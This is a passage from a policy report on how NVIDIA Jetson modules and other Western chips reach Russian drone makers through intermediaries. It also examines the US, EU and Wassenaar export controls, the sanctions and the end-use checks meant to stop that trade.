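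Bickett, a lawyer, wrote the other study, *Beneath the Harbor* (2024), for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, which campaigns against Hong Kong's government and wants the US to sanction the city's banks. He examined goods in the December 2023 records that were on the Common High Priority Items List, the US, EU and allied list of the products Russia most wants for its war. NVIDIA ranked fifth among manufacturers by value, with $3.52 million in 16 shipments, while Texas Instruments, which makes cheap chips in bulk, appeared 1,492 times. The average NVIDIA shipment was worth $220,000, enough to buy about 550 Orin Nano kits at the current price or roughly one server full of NVIDIA's best data-center chips.

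Bickett also investigated the senders, including Piraclinos, a Hong Kong company whose website advertises charcoal and fertilizer. The records list no shipments of either from Piraclinos to Russia in 2022 or 2023, but in December 2023 alone it sent more than $2.5 million of circuits and other high-priority goods to VMK, a Russian company. The US had sanctioned VMK three months earlier for supplying a developer of military electronic-warfare systems. Piraclinos's listed owners and directors lived in Cyprus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan and changed often, and one of them was a director of 176 Hong Kong companies. Bickett concludes that Piraclinos is probably a front, possibly for VMK.

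Such companies are easy to replace. After the US sanctioned Arttronix, a Hong Kong firm that had reshipped drone parts to Iran, its owner dissolved it and resumed business under another name. But some intermediaries are old and stable. A Hong Kong freight company that has operated since at least 2009 appears in the December records as the sender of 118 cargoes and the handler of 658 more for 21 other senders.

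In an investigation from December 5, 2026, Yle's journalists found in customs data that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of NVIDIA products since February 2022, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026). The EU or the US had already restricted most of the goods when they were exported. More than 300 companies from around the world, above all from China, supplied them, and most made only one shipment. Yle found no direct deliveries by NVIDIA. Nearly 80 of the suppliers, about a quarter, have ended up on US or EU sanctions lists.

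A 2026 report that Bickett co-wrote on European technology shows a different pattern. It found parts passing through "the same small group of repeat Hong Kong intermediaries", according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026). StateWatch's *At Least $200M Worth of Microchips, Military and Dual-Use Equipment Reached Russia* describes how the researchers combined customs data and company registers with Ukrainian soldiers' reports on parts from recovered weapons, and documented more than $200 million of supplies.

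Both findings can be true. Yle counted shipments of one brand, and a trader who sold NVIDIA goods once may have sold other companies' chips every week. A few firms may also account for much of the money even if most firms appear only once, as Malachor's two shipments suggest. The difference matters for enforcement because governments can watch a small group of regular traders far more easily than hundreds of firms that may never trade again.

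Customs records do not show what a seller knew. For NordSINT's *Gone fishing* (2026), investigators sent undercover messages to Chinese manufacturers of drone components and concluded from the replies that the companies intended to supply Russia's arms industry. The replies do not prove that the companies delivered anything, but they weaken the defense that suppliers do not know who their customers are.

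### What the totals leave out

The table lists these studies alongside a much broader New York Times study, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production* summarizes.

| Study | Senders and goods covered | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomfret and Martina | Hong Kong senders, NVIDIA goods | August–December 2023 | $17.6 million |
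| Bickett | Hong Kong senders, high-priority NVIDIA goods | December 2023 | $3.52 million |
| Yle, in nra.lv | Senders worldwide, NVIDIA goods | Since February 2022 | Over €100 million |
| New York Times, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre | More than 6,000 companies, restricted chips of all brands | Since the 2022 invasion | Nearly $4 billion |

None of these totals is specific to edge AI modules. NVIDIA also makes graphics cards for games and office computers, and data-center processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) cites an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus into shell companies that sent H100 and H200 data-center processors to Russia through China.

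The share of Yle's €100 million made up of modules is unknown. If modules at €400 each made up 1% of it, Russia would have received 2,500 of them. If they made up half, it would have received 125,000. The smaller number would be enough for prototypes and a modest production run, while the larger could equip a large part of a drone fleet. Quoting the €100 million as the value of chips in Russian weapons goes beyond what Yle found.

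The product codes on customs forms do little to narrow this down. One code, "other units of automatic data processing machines", covers graphics cards and much else. The largest Hong Kong sender in Bickett's December data used it for its two biggest shipments, which it described only as computing devices from MSI, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Bickett suspected that they were graphics cards with NVIDIA or AMD processors but could not verify this.

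The MSI cargoes also show how the totals could miss modules. A computer built around an NVIDIA processor may be recorded under the name of the company that assembled it, so a shipment of Leetop computers could contain hundreds of Jetsons and add nothing to NVIDIA's total. Some declarations are also wrong. The most valuable Piraclinos cargo, worth $2.03 million, was declared as amplifiers from Compound Photonics, a company that made tiny displays and no amplifiers.

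Other goods may never appear in Russian customs data, because Kazakhstan and Russia belong to the same customs union and goods cross their border without customs checks. Kazakhstan's foreign minister has said this makes it "very difficult" to prevent sanctions evasion, according to *Kazakhstan has become a pathway for the supply of Russia's war machine* by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. OCCRP had to infer the traffic in complete drones from Kazakhstan's own imports, which were too small to appear in the 2021 statistics and then grew after the invasion.

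The studies in the table are also less independent than they look. Reuters and Bickett used the same C4ADS records, and Bickett's figure for December is exactly one-fifth of the Reuters figure for five months. This may be a coincidence, but Bickett's figure should not count as confirmation of the Reuters figure.

Yle's total seems low next to theirs. Spread evenly over nearly five years, €100 million is about €1.7 million a month, while Hong Kong senders alone averaged $3.5 million a month in late 2023. Trade may have peaked around then. Yle's records may also be less complete or end well before December 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether enforcement has reduced the flow.

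### From the seller to the military buyer

Mvizion, a company in Uzbekistan, is the clearest published case of an intermediary that handled NVIDIA goods and had links to a drone program. According to Tashkent Times, its owner registered it on June 14, 2022, less than four months after the invasion, with capital of one million soums (about $90). Kun.uz's *EU includes Uzbekistan's Mvizion company in the list of sanctions* relays findings that draw on Important Stories, a Russian investigative news site. Customs data showed that Mvizion had sent $1.8 million of goods, including products from NVIDIA and another US company, Hitech Global, to a Russian company called ID Solutions. The same man owned Mvizion and ID Solutions. Before the war, ID Solutions had bought from Hitech Global directly, so Mvizion seems to have replaced a trade link that the sanctions had cut.

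The US restricted exports to Mvizion in November 2023, and the UK and the EU sanctioned it over the next three months. The US said it acted because the company had taken part in schemes to buy and develop drones for the Russian army, according to bne IntelliNews' *UK slaps sanctions on Uzbek company Mvizion*. This links the intermediary to military drones, but it does not link a particular NVIDIA product to a particular weapon. The EU listed Mvizion at the same time as ZALA Aero, whose Lancet contains a Jetson, but the joint listing does not show that either company supplied the other.

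In the Finnish case, Luminor, a logistics company in Vantaa, near Helsinki, delivered NVIDIA chips from Finland at least once to Mayak, a St. Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Customs data lists another Finnish company, Finnlife, as the agent for a separate delivery of NVIDIA computer equipment from Turkey to Mayak. Such agents usually handle the customs papers and arrange transport. Finnlife had worked closely with Luminor on trade with Russia, and Mayak was already a customer. Finnlife's owner denies breaking sanctions and says that EU customs authorities cleared all of the company's cargo. "Chips" and "computer equipment" are too vague to show whether either delivery contained a Jetson, and it is not known where the goods went after Mayak.

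The best evidence tracing parts to a drone maker concerns components other than AI modules. *How Western Tech Entered Russia's Drone-Production Pipeline, Before and After the Invasion* (Kiyan and Bacic, 2025) uses trade records to follow SMT-Aylogik, a Russian company that bought electronics for the manufacturer of the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone. Before the invasion, SMT-Aylogik imported in bulk from a small group of German and Chinese suppliers. Afterwards it lost all but one of its direct German partners and found new suppliers in China, Turkey and India. One Chinese firm sent more than 1,900 shipments in a year and a half. A Turkish firm sent more than 750 and kept shipping for some months after the US sanctioned it in September 2023. The US had sanctioned SMT-Aylogik in May 2023, after which its trade shrank but did not stop.

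In this case the weapons maker used a specialist buyer and did not deal with foreign sellers at all. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Company Drake Procurements for JSC Alabuga* describes a similar arrangement, in which a company buys for the plant where Russia builds Shaheds. A foreign seller who looked up the name on the order would have found an electronics importer. Nothing shows that NVIDIA modules took these routes, but a Russian drone factory has no reason to buy its computers differently from its circuit boards, and NVIDIA's customers face the same problem as the sellers in these cases.

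### Charges, sanctions and convictions

Most official action in these cases consists of sanctions listings. A government can list a company without a trial, based on its own assessment and often using intelligence it does not publish. A listing is therefore evidence of what officials believe, but weaker evidence of what happened than a conviction would be.

Prosecutors have gone further in Finland, where Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions. He denies the charges, and as of early December 2026 a court had yet to decide the case.

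Finnish Customs announced criminal proceedings over drone exports in 2023. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Criminal proceedings launched in Finland for sanctions-busting drone shipment to Russia* (2023) reports that the case concerned 3,500 drones worth more than €2 million and €600,000 of microprocessor control units and semiconductor components. On paper, the goods were only passing through Russia to other countries, but investigators believed they had stayed there. Online.UA's *Yle: Two Finnish companies are suspected of supplying thousands of drones to Russia* adds that there were six suspects, one in custody, and that a customs official saw signs that someone in Russia had directed the operation. These were suspicions at the start of a case, and they concerned complete drones and other electronics, not NVIDIA modules.

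Ukrainian victims of the war are also suing several chip makers and the distributor Mouser in a civil case in Texas. The court had not decided the case in May, when Gerut (2026) wrote about it in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. If the suit succeeds, the risk of having to pay damages would give distributors a financial reason to find out what happens to their goods after the first sale.

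## Which rules already apply to these modules?

A US or European company may not sell a Jetson to Russia, but it can usually send one to Hong Kong without an export license. Export controls are based first on what a product can do, and by that measure these modules are ordinary computers. The restrictions that matter depend on where a module goes, who receives it and what they use it for. A seller may know none of this if the module is later resold two or three times.

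### How US law classifies a Jetson

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on dual-use goods. It keeps a list of items, each with an Export Control Classification Number. *The Commerce Control List*, as published on the government's eCFR website as of August 12, 2026, assigns the label EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, to goods that BIS regulates but does not list. Most consumer goods are EAR99.

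NVIDIA has put its small computers in several export-control classes. *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on its developer forum, lists the Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial, an older module, as 5A992.c. Another thread, *ECCN for Drive AGX*, lists two related driving computers, DRIVE AGX Xavier and DRIVE AGX Orin, as EAR99. A compliance guide from NVIDIA (2025) puts the newer DRIVE AGX Thor in a third class, 4A994.l. *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, a listing from the distributor Arrow, puts the most powerful current Jetson in 5A992.c. The Jetson Orin modules came out between the two Jetsons listed as 5A992.c, so they are probably in that class too.

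Class 5A992.c covers mass-market products that use encryption, as any computer does when it opens a secure web page, and has nothing to do with AI. 4A994.l covers computers with moderately fast chips. BIS controls both classes only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the class alone creates a license requirement for just a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Lenovo's *Export classification notice* says that buyers can re-export a Lenovo product in 5A992.c except to a short list of embargoed countries, which does not include Russia. A different part of the regulations bans sending such goods to Russia, and an exporter who relied on the notice alone would miss it.

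NVIDIA has a lookup page for its classifications but offers them for information only and leaves compliance to the user. A small reseller therefore has to find the right code and then work out which other rules apply.

### Why the rules on AI chips miss them

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) explained that China wanted these chips to develop AI models that could improve the design and use of advanced weapons. That concern is mostly about data centers, where thousands of chips train large models, and BIS set its thresholds accordingly.

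The main entry, 3A090, measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). In terms of the ratings on a datasheet,

TPP = TOPS × bit length,

where the bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do more operations a second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts its 4-bit and 8-bit ratings on the same scale. The main threshold is 4,800. The Orin Nano's advertised 67 TOPS at 8 bits gives

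67 × 8 = 536,

or 11% of the threshold. Even that is too high, because the 67 TOPS are sparse and only dense figures count. With 33 dense TOPS, the module's TPP is 264.

The table repeats the calculation for three larger modules. The Thor figures come from a datasheet by NVIDIA (2026), and the AGX Orin's 275 TOPS comes from NVIDIA's *Buy Jetson*. The AGX Orin's dense value is assumed to be half its sparse value, as it is for the Orin Nano.

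| Module | TPP from the sparse rating | TPP from the dense rating, which counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 536 | 264 |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 2,200 | about 1,100 |
| Jetson T4000 (Thor) | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 8,280 | 4,140 |

The T5000, the largest current Jetson, is 14% below the main threshold of 4,800. BIS also requires exporters to add up all the processing units on a chip. Adding the T5000's ordinary graphics arithmetic and its vision accelerator, both listed on the datasheet, brings the total to about 4,440, still below the threshold.

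However, 3A090 has lower thresholds for chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area. It covers a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 1.6. To stay below that density, the T5000's processor would have to be larger than

4,140 ÷ 1.6 = 2,588 square millimeters,

about three times the size of the largest single chip that factories normally make. The T5000 would therefore be a controlled product but for one exemption, and the same is true of the T4000. The exemption is for chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. It carries over to computers built around such chips. NVIDIA markets Thor for robots.

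A successor only 16% faster than the T5000 would reach 4,800 and lose the exemption. Even then, the entry provides license exceptions for powerful chips that are not meant for data centers. These exceptions let exporters who meet certain conditions ship without applying for an individual license.

None of this would stop a drone maker, who doesn't need the most powerful modules. The lowest threshold in 3A090 is 1,600, six times the Orin Nano's TPP. The Rockchip RK3588, at 6 TOPS, has a TPP of 48. Performance is a reasonable way to identify chips for training large models, but a threshold low enough to cover either of these chips would also cover ordinary laptops. Microsoft requires Copilot+ PCs to have a neural processor of at least 40 TOPS, which at 8 bits is a TPP of at least 320.

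The latest US rule on AI chips, which took effect on November 19, does not change this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 45,000 Orin Nanos, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Orin Nanos would not count toward that total anyway, because they fall outside 3A090. The law firm's list of changes includes new license requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, among them Malaysia and Singapore, but no lower thresholds. The Chip Security Act,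 proposed in Congress in 2025 to require location checks on chips, also defined its scope by 3A090 and related entries.

### The bans on sales to Russia

A module's export class makes almost no difference if it is going to Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US began to require a license to send Russia or Belarus nearly anything on its control list, including items classed as 5A992.c or 4A994.l, and BIS refuses most applications. BIS also restricts some EAR99 goods by tariff code, the product code on customs forms. Since May 2023 these restrictions have covered all of tariff chapter 84, which includes computers. Arrow lists the Thor kit under code 8471.50, which is in that chapter, so the kit would need a license for Russia even if it were EAR99.

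The American ban also applies to goods that are already abroad. A Hong Kong trader who re-exports a Jetson to Moscow without a US license breaks US law, even if no American takes part in the sale. BIS also claims authority over many foreign-made products if their makers used US technology or equipment.

The European Union bans exports to Russia of dual-use goods and of a long list of other electronics. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/746* (2024) extended the ban to components for developing and producing drones. EU sanctions bind EU citizens and companies, and anybody doing business within the EU. They do not normally apply to a trader in Hong Kong who resells a European product to Russia.

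The EU has tried to make up for this with contracts. Since March 2024, an EU company that sells certain sensitive goods outside the bloc has had to include a clause forbidding the buyer to re-export them to Russia. Sales to close partners, such as the US and Japan, are exempt. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as a penalty payment, and the exporter must report any breach it discovers to the authorities. The clause gives the exporter a claim against its own customer, but not against a company that customer resells to, unless the customer repeated the clause in that sale. A penalty is also unlikely to deter a shell company with no assets.

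The goods that need such a clause include those on the Common High Priority List, which Bickett used to sort the Hong Kong shipments. The US, the EU, the UK and Japan drew up the list from what investigators found in Russian weapons and what Russia needs to build more. The February 2024 version has 50 tariff codes in four tiers. Integrated circuits are in the first tier. Code 8471.50, the one on the Thor listing, is in the third, and the code covering graphics cards is in the fourth.

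The list's member governments already forbid sending these goods to Russia. The list adds no ban of its own, but gives exporters, banks and customs officers a short set of codes to watch in trade with other countries. Since December 2024, EU exporters of goods on the list have had to assess the risk that their products will end up in Russia, and take steps to reduce it.

Tariff codes are easy to check by computer, but the check depends on traders filling in the form honestly and accurately. Computer parts have their own code, 8473.30, which is not on the list. A trader could avoid attention by declaring bare modules as computer parts, without having to invent a product, though no published case shows anyone doing this with a Jetson.

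### Military uses and listed buyers

Outside Russia and Belarus, US law restricts these modules mainly according to who buys them and how they are used. The military end-use rule requires a license when an exporter knows that an item is for a military user, or for making or maintaining military equipment, in certain countries. For China, the rule applies only to listed classes, which include 5A992 but not EAR99. An exporter would therefore need a license to knowingly sell a Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial to a Chinese army laboratory, but this rule would not require one for the EAR99 driving computer of the same generation. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster.

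A separate rule on missiles and drones also covers EAR99 goods. It requires a license if the exporter knows that an item will go into a rocket or unmanned aircraft with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries, including Russia, China and Iran. The Shahed, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometers, meets the range threshold, but an FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometers does not, even though it could use the same module.

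NVIDIA's terms of sale are stricter than these rules in one respect. The retailer's notice in Waveshare's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* says that NVIDIA prohibits sales to Russia, Belarus, Iran and several other places, and that the product is not for military or aerospace use. The notice makes no exception for the armies of friendly countries. If a buyer ignores these terms, enforcement is left to the seller unless the buyer has also broken an export rule.

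BIS can also restrict exports to specific companies by putting them on its Entity List. An exporter usually needs a license to send a listed company anything under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods. The EU keeps a comparable list of companies that support Russia's military. In February 2024, the Council added 27 names, including firms outside Russia that trade in electronic components.

The owner of a listed company can set up a new one under another name, as the owner of the Hong Kong firm Arttronix did. To counter this, BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List in June 2024, which helps when dozens of shell companies share one secretary's office. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the ownership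 can be direct or indirect, and that the shares of several listed owners are added together. If two listed companies each owned 30% of a trading firm, the rule would cover that firm even if it weren't listed itself.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, after it had been in force for six weeks. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two countries. As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not automatically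 subject to its parent's restrictions, though the US Treasury applies its own 50% test to companies on its main sanctions list.

It is hard to judge how much the suspension helps Russian buyers. The rule would work best against ordinary subsidiaries with accurate ownership records. An exporter who checked the company register for a suspected front such as Piraclinos would have found no listed owner.

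### What a seller has to know

Many of these rules depend on what the seller knows. The US regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A company that ignores an obvious warning sign, or tells its staff not to ask, can therefore be liable. But BIS's guidance says that without such signs, exporters have no general duty to verify what a customer tells them.

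In the earlier example, modules pass from a Hong Kong distributor to a robotics firm, then to a trader and on to Russia. They are probably classified under 5A992.c, so NVIDIA or its distributor needs no license to ship them to Hong Kong. If the distributor and the robotics firm see no warning signs, neither has to ask where the modules will go next. The trader's shipment to Russia clearly violates US law. BIS can impose a civil penalty for it without proving that the trader knew the rules, but a prison sentence requires proof of willful conduct.

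The companies in this chain that care most about their standing with the US government have done nothing unlawful. The one that has broken the law may be a shell company that is hard to prosecute, which helps explain why most official action consists of listings.

If the buyer had instead been a fertilizer seller founded in the summer of 2022 that wanted five hundred modules and refused to say why, the distributor could hardly claim ignorance and would be liable. Careful smugglers will try to look like the robotics firm, and governments rely on customer screening and inspections of buyers to catch those who succeed.

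EU law also protects sellers who had no reasonable cause to suspect that they were infringing the sanctions. In 2024 the EU tightened its ban on circumvention somewhat, so that it now covers people who are aware that their actions may help somebody evade sanctions and accept that possibility. Exporters of high-priority goods must also assess risks, and an exporter who has written down a risk cannot easily deny having thought of it. Neither the wider ban nor the duty to assess risks applies to the trader in Hong Kong.

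US export controls depend on what the exporter knows, even for the most powerful chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a license when it has "knowledge" that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. This test is much harder to apply to a $399 board, which doesn't have a data center's large building, operator, power contract or long-term relationship with suppliers.

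### Hong Kong and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The trader's shipment may violate US law but be legal in Hong Kong, which implements sanctions adopted by the United Nations Security Council but not those of individual countries or blocs. In October 2022, when a sanctioned Russian businessman's yacht was in the harbor, the city's chief executive, John Lee, said the government could not act without a legal basis. The Security Council will not provide one, because Russia is a permanent member and can veto any resolution against itself.

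Other transit countries also decline to adopt Western sanctions, though Turkey and Kazakhstan have restricted trade with Russia in some high-priority goods under US and EU pressure. These are political decisions that either government can reverse, and a trader can move to another country faster than diplomats can persuade its government to restrict trade.

The Wassenaar Arrangement might be a natural place for a common rule because it is the main international forum for coordinating controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It was set up in 1996 and has 42 members. They agree on lists of items, then each puts the lists into national law and makes its own licensing decisions.

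Russia is a member, and the Arrangement works by consensus, so it can block any new entry aimed at its supply of drone parts. It has used this power against many proposals since 2022. The founding document also says the Arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states. In 2003 members did agree to control unlisted dual-use goods for military use in countries under a UN arms embargo or a regional one that the exporting state has joined. There is no UN embargo on Russia, for the same reason there are no UN sanctions.

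Even without Russia's veto, the Arrangement would have trouble controlling these modules. Its encryption controls exempt mass-market products, which the United States places in the less strictly controlled class 5A992.c. A member that follows the common lists can let a Jetson go to almost any country without a license. China and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and membership does not oblige a country to treat Russia as a forbidden destination. After the invasion, the company that bought parts for the Orlan-10 drone found new suppliers in Turkey and India, which are both members.

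Governments can work around the veto by acting in smaller groups. In September 2024 the US introduced worldwide license requirements for several technologies, including cryogenic chips for quantum computers, with an exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The eCFR still lists these entries. This approach suits products that a few allied countries make for a small number of laboratories. For a mass-market computer, a worldwide requirement would subject sales to schools, factories and hobbyists to the same licensing process as sales to arms traders, and it would not bind the Chinese companies that make competing chips.

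## Do checks on buyers stop diversion?

A ban on sending modules to Russia has little effect unless someone finds out where the modules go. Governments try to do this through end-use monitoring, which means checking, before or after delivery, that the declared user has the exported item and is using it as declared. The United States has three such programs and Germany has a smaller one. Their inspectors spend most of their time on weapons and sensitive technology, and will rarely see a $399 module. Distributors, manufacturers, courts and informants can catch some sales that inspectors miss.

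### Visits by inspectors

BIS checks dual-use exports. In a pre-license check, officials look into a foreign buyer before deciding on a license application. In a post-shipment verification, they visit the buyer after delivery and ask to see the goods.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how a check on a buyer works. An analyst searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for a transaction that looks risky. BIS arranges a visit through the US embassy and the foreign government. An export control officer, usually stationed abroad, then goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects documents.

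The analyst proposes one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the item as the license and the regulations require. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer could not find it. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the analyst should add the company to an internal watch list so that BIS examines its future license applications more closely. An unfavorable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation.

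The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks. Export control officers did about 88% of all checks. BIS had 11 of these officers in fiscal 2022 and 2023. With that many, each would have had to make about 147 checks in fiscal 2025, or nearly three a week. Congress has since provided money to hire more.

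The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers weapons and other defense goods that US companies sell abroad under the department's licenses. Officials compare the names on license applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entries and choose some applications for a check before licensing, before shipment or after delivery. They started more than 390 checks in fiscal 2025 and closed more than 350, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of these, 27% were unfavorable, down from more than a third the year before. The most common problem in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In nine cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign company existed.

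The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government itself supplies to other governments. Military staff at US embassies make at least one routine check each quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For the most sensitive equipment, they inspect the storage site once a year and count the items by serial number. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites staff in one country who said such a count revealed that some night-vision devices were missing. The Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025.

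GAO found earlier that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect whether a recipient used a weapon for an unauthorized purpose. The problem with edge AI modules is mostly how they are used, because a board that is lawful in a delivery robot is forbidden in a Russian drone.

Germany's post-shipment controls, introduced in 2015, cover small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms exported to state buyers, mainly outside the EU and NATO. The buyer must agree to a later inspection before Germany grants the export license. In 2025, inspectors went to Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil, according to the German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026). If a country refuses an inspection or has passed the guns on, Germany normally stops supplying it with weapons of war until it fixes the problem. This is a serious threat to a police force that needs spare parts, but not to a trading firm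 whose owner can close it and open another.

| Program | Goods covered | Latest figures for checks | Bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | Dual-use exports, licensed or not | 1,840 in fiscal 2025 | 20% unfavorable or unverified in Russia-related checks, fiscal 2022–23 |
| Blue Lantern | Licensed commercial arms exports | Over 350 closed in fiscal 2025 | 27% unfavorable |
| Golden Sentry | Arms supplied by the US government to other governments | At least one routine check per quarter, yearly counts of sensitive items | Over 150 possible violations on file |
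| German post-shipment controls | Small arms and some other firearms | Visits to four countries in 2025 | Not stated |

### Why inspectors seldom see a module

Blue Lantern, Golden Sentry and the German controls all start from an arms license or a recorded arms transfer, and selling a Jetson involves neither. BIS's pre-license checks require a license application, but a seller can usually send a Jetson to Hong Kong without one.

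Post-shipment verifications are the exception, because BIS can select unlicensed shipments for them. Its analysts look for goods that might pass through third countries to Russia. An officer could therefore visit a Hong Kong distributor that had received a crate of Jetsons from the US, but this is unlikely.

NVIDIA does not appear to publish the number of Jetsons it sells, so the best available comparison is with exports of all kinds. In a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the auditors counted 1,786,369 exports from the US to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. BIS selected 174 of them for a post-shipment verification:

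174 ÷ 1,786,369 = 0.0097%,

or about one in 10,000. To check even 1% of these exports, BIS would need almost 18,000 visits a year in China and Hong Kong, nearly ten times the number of checks it made in the whole world in 2025.

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, saying that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, since analysts choose their cases and a suspicious shipment of electronics is more likely to prompt a visit than a shipment of soybeans. But the figures count only goods that leave the United States, so the 1.8 million exports would not include a module shipped directly from an Asian factory to a distributor in Hong Kong.

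The choice of cases was also haphazard. The auditors interviewed the eight analysts who had selected the Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. One searched the last 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say whether they used BIS's guidelines on which shipments were risky, and one had not heard of them. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS has agreed to write fuller procedures and is introducing automated tools as funding allows. It rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would tempt staff to rush.

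BIS left some checks unfinished and acted late or not at all on the results of others. Of the 642 verifications it opened in China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. In the Russia-related cases, staff took more than a year to put 23 of the 94 unverified parties on the watch list and never added another 15. One of the unverified companies was supposedly based in Hong Kong but had no premises there and did not respond to the request for a check. The officer recommended putting it on the public Unverified List, which BIS uses to warn other exporters, but the analyst did not nominate it.

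Even a well-run visit could miss a diversion. In the earlier example of the fifty modules, an officer who visited the Hong Kong distributor would see a genuine invoice made out to a genuine robotics firm. To discover the diversion, the officer would also have to visit the robotics firm and then the trader, and both would have to open their books. A missile is easier to monitor because the recipient government has promised not to pass it on, and inspectors can return every year to check its serial number.

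### Screening buyers and tracing parts

A distributor sees every order it fills, so it can examine far more sales than any government. It usually starts by checking the buyer's name and address against government lists, which software can do in seconds. It is then supposed to watch for warning signs that BIS calls red flags, such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what the product is for, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, or a freight company listed as the final destination. The fertilizer seller in the earlier example should fail on the first two, but a new company with a website about robots would pass.

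Small orders are harder to screen because they earn distributors so little. If a distributor earns 10% on a $399 kit, it makes about $40, which would not pay for an hour of a compliance officer's time. A shop can afford to check names automatically, but not to telephone every student who orders a kit. The guidance on preventing diversion that BIS published in May 2025 concerns advanced chips for training AI models, not small modules. Distributors rarely disclose how many orders they turn down, so outsiders can't easily judge how well their screening works.

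Tracing starts from the wreckage and works back to the sale. Once the manufacturer has named its first customer, investigators can question each later buyer until a company has no records or refuses to answer. A refusal is useful because it identifies a company that the manufacturer can tell distributors to stop supplying and that a government can put on a sanctions list.

Tracing a single module is unlikely to achieve much. The one in the S-71M missile was at least ten months old when Ukraine announced the find, and a shell company can close in less time than that. Tracing many modules would be more useful. If fifteen of twenty modules from different wrecks had passed through the same distributor, NVIDIA could put pressure on that distributor, which it supplies and which has a business to lose. There is no public case of anyone tracing a Jetson from a Russian weapon to the company that diverted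 it, though officials and manufacturers may have done so privately.

Governments also put pressure on manufacturers. A US Commerce Department official told Reuters in 2024 that the department was talking to "any company whose items are showing up on the battlefield", in a report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The official did not name the companies or say what they had agreed to do. Intel told Reuters it requires its distributors to follow the same export rules it does, and Texas Instruments said it strongly opposes the use of its chips in Russian military equipment.

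### Lawsuits and rewards for informants

Five Ukrainians are suing Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and Mouser in federal court in Dallas over chips in Russian weapons (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*). They allege that the companies kept dealing with distributors whose links to sanctioned parties were already public (Euronews, 2025). A Mouser executive told Euronews that the company respected the legal process.

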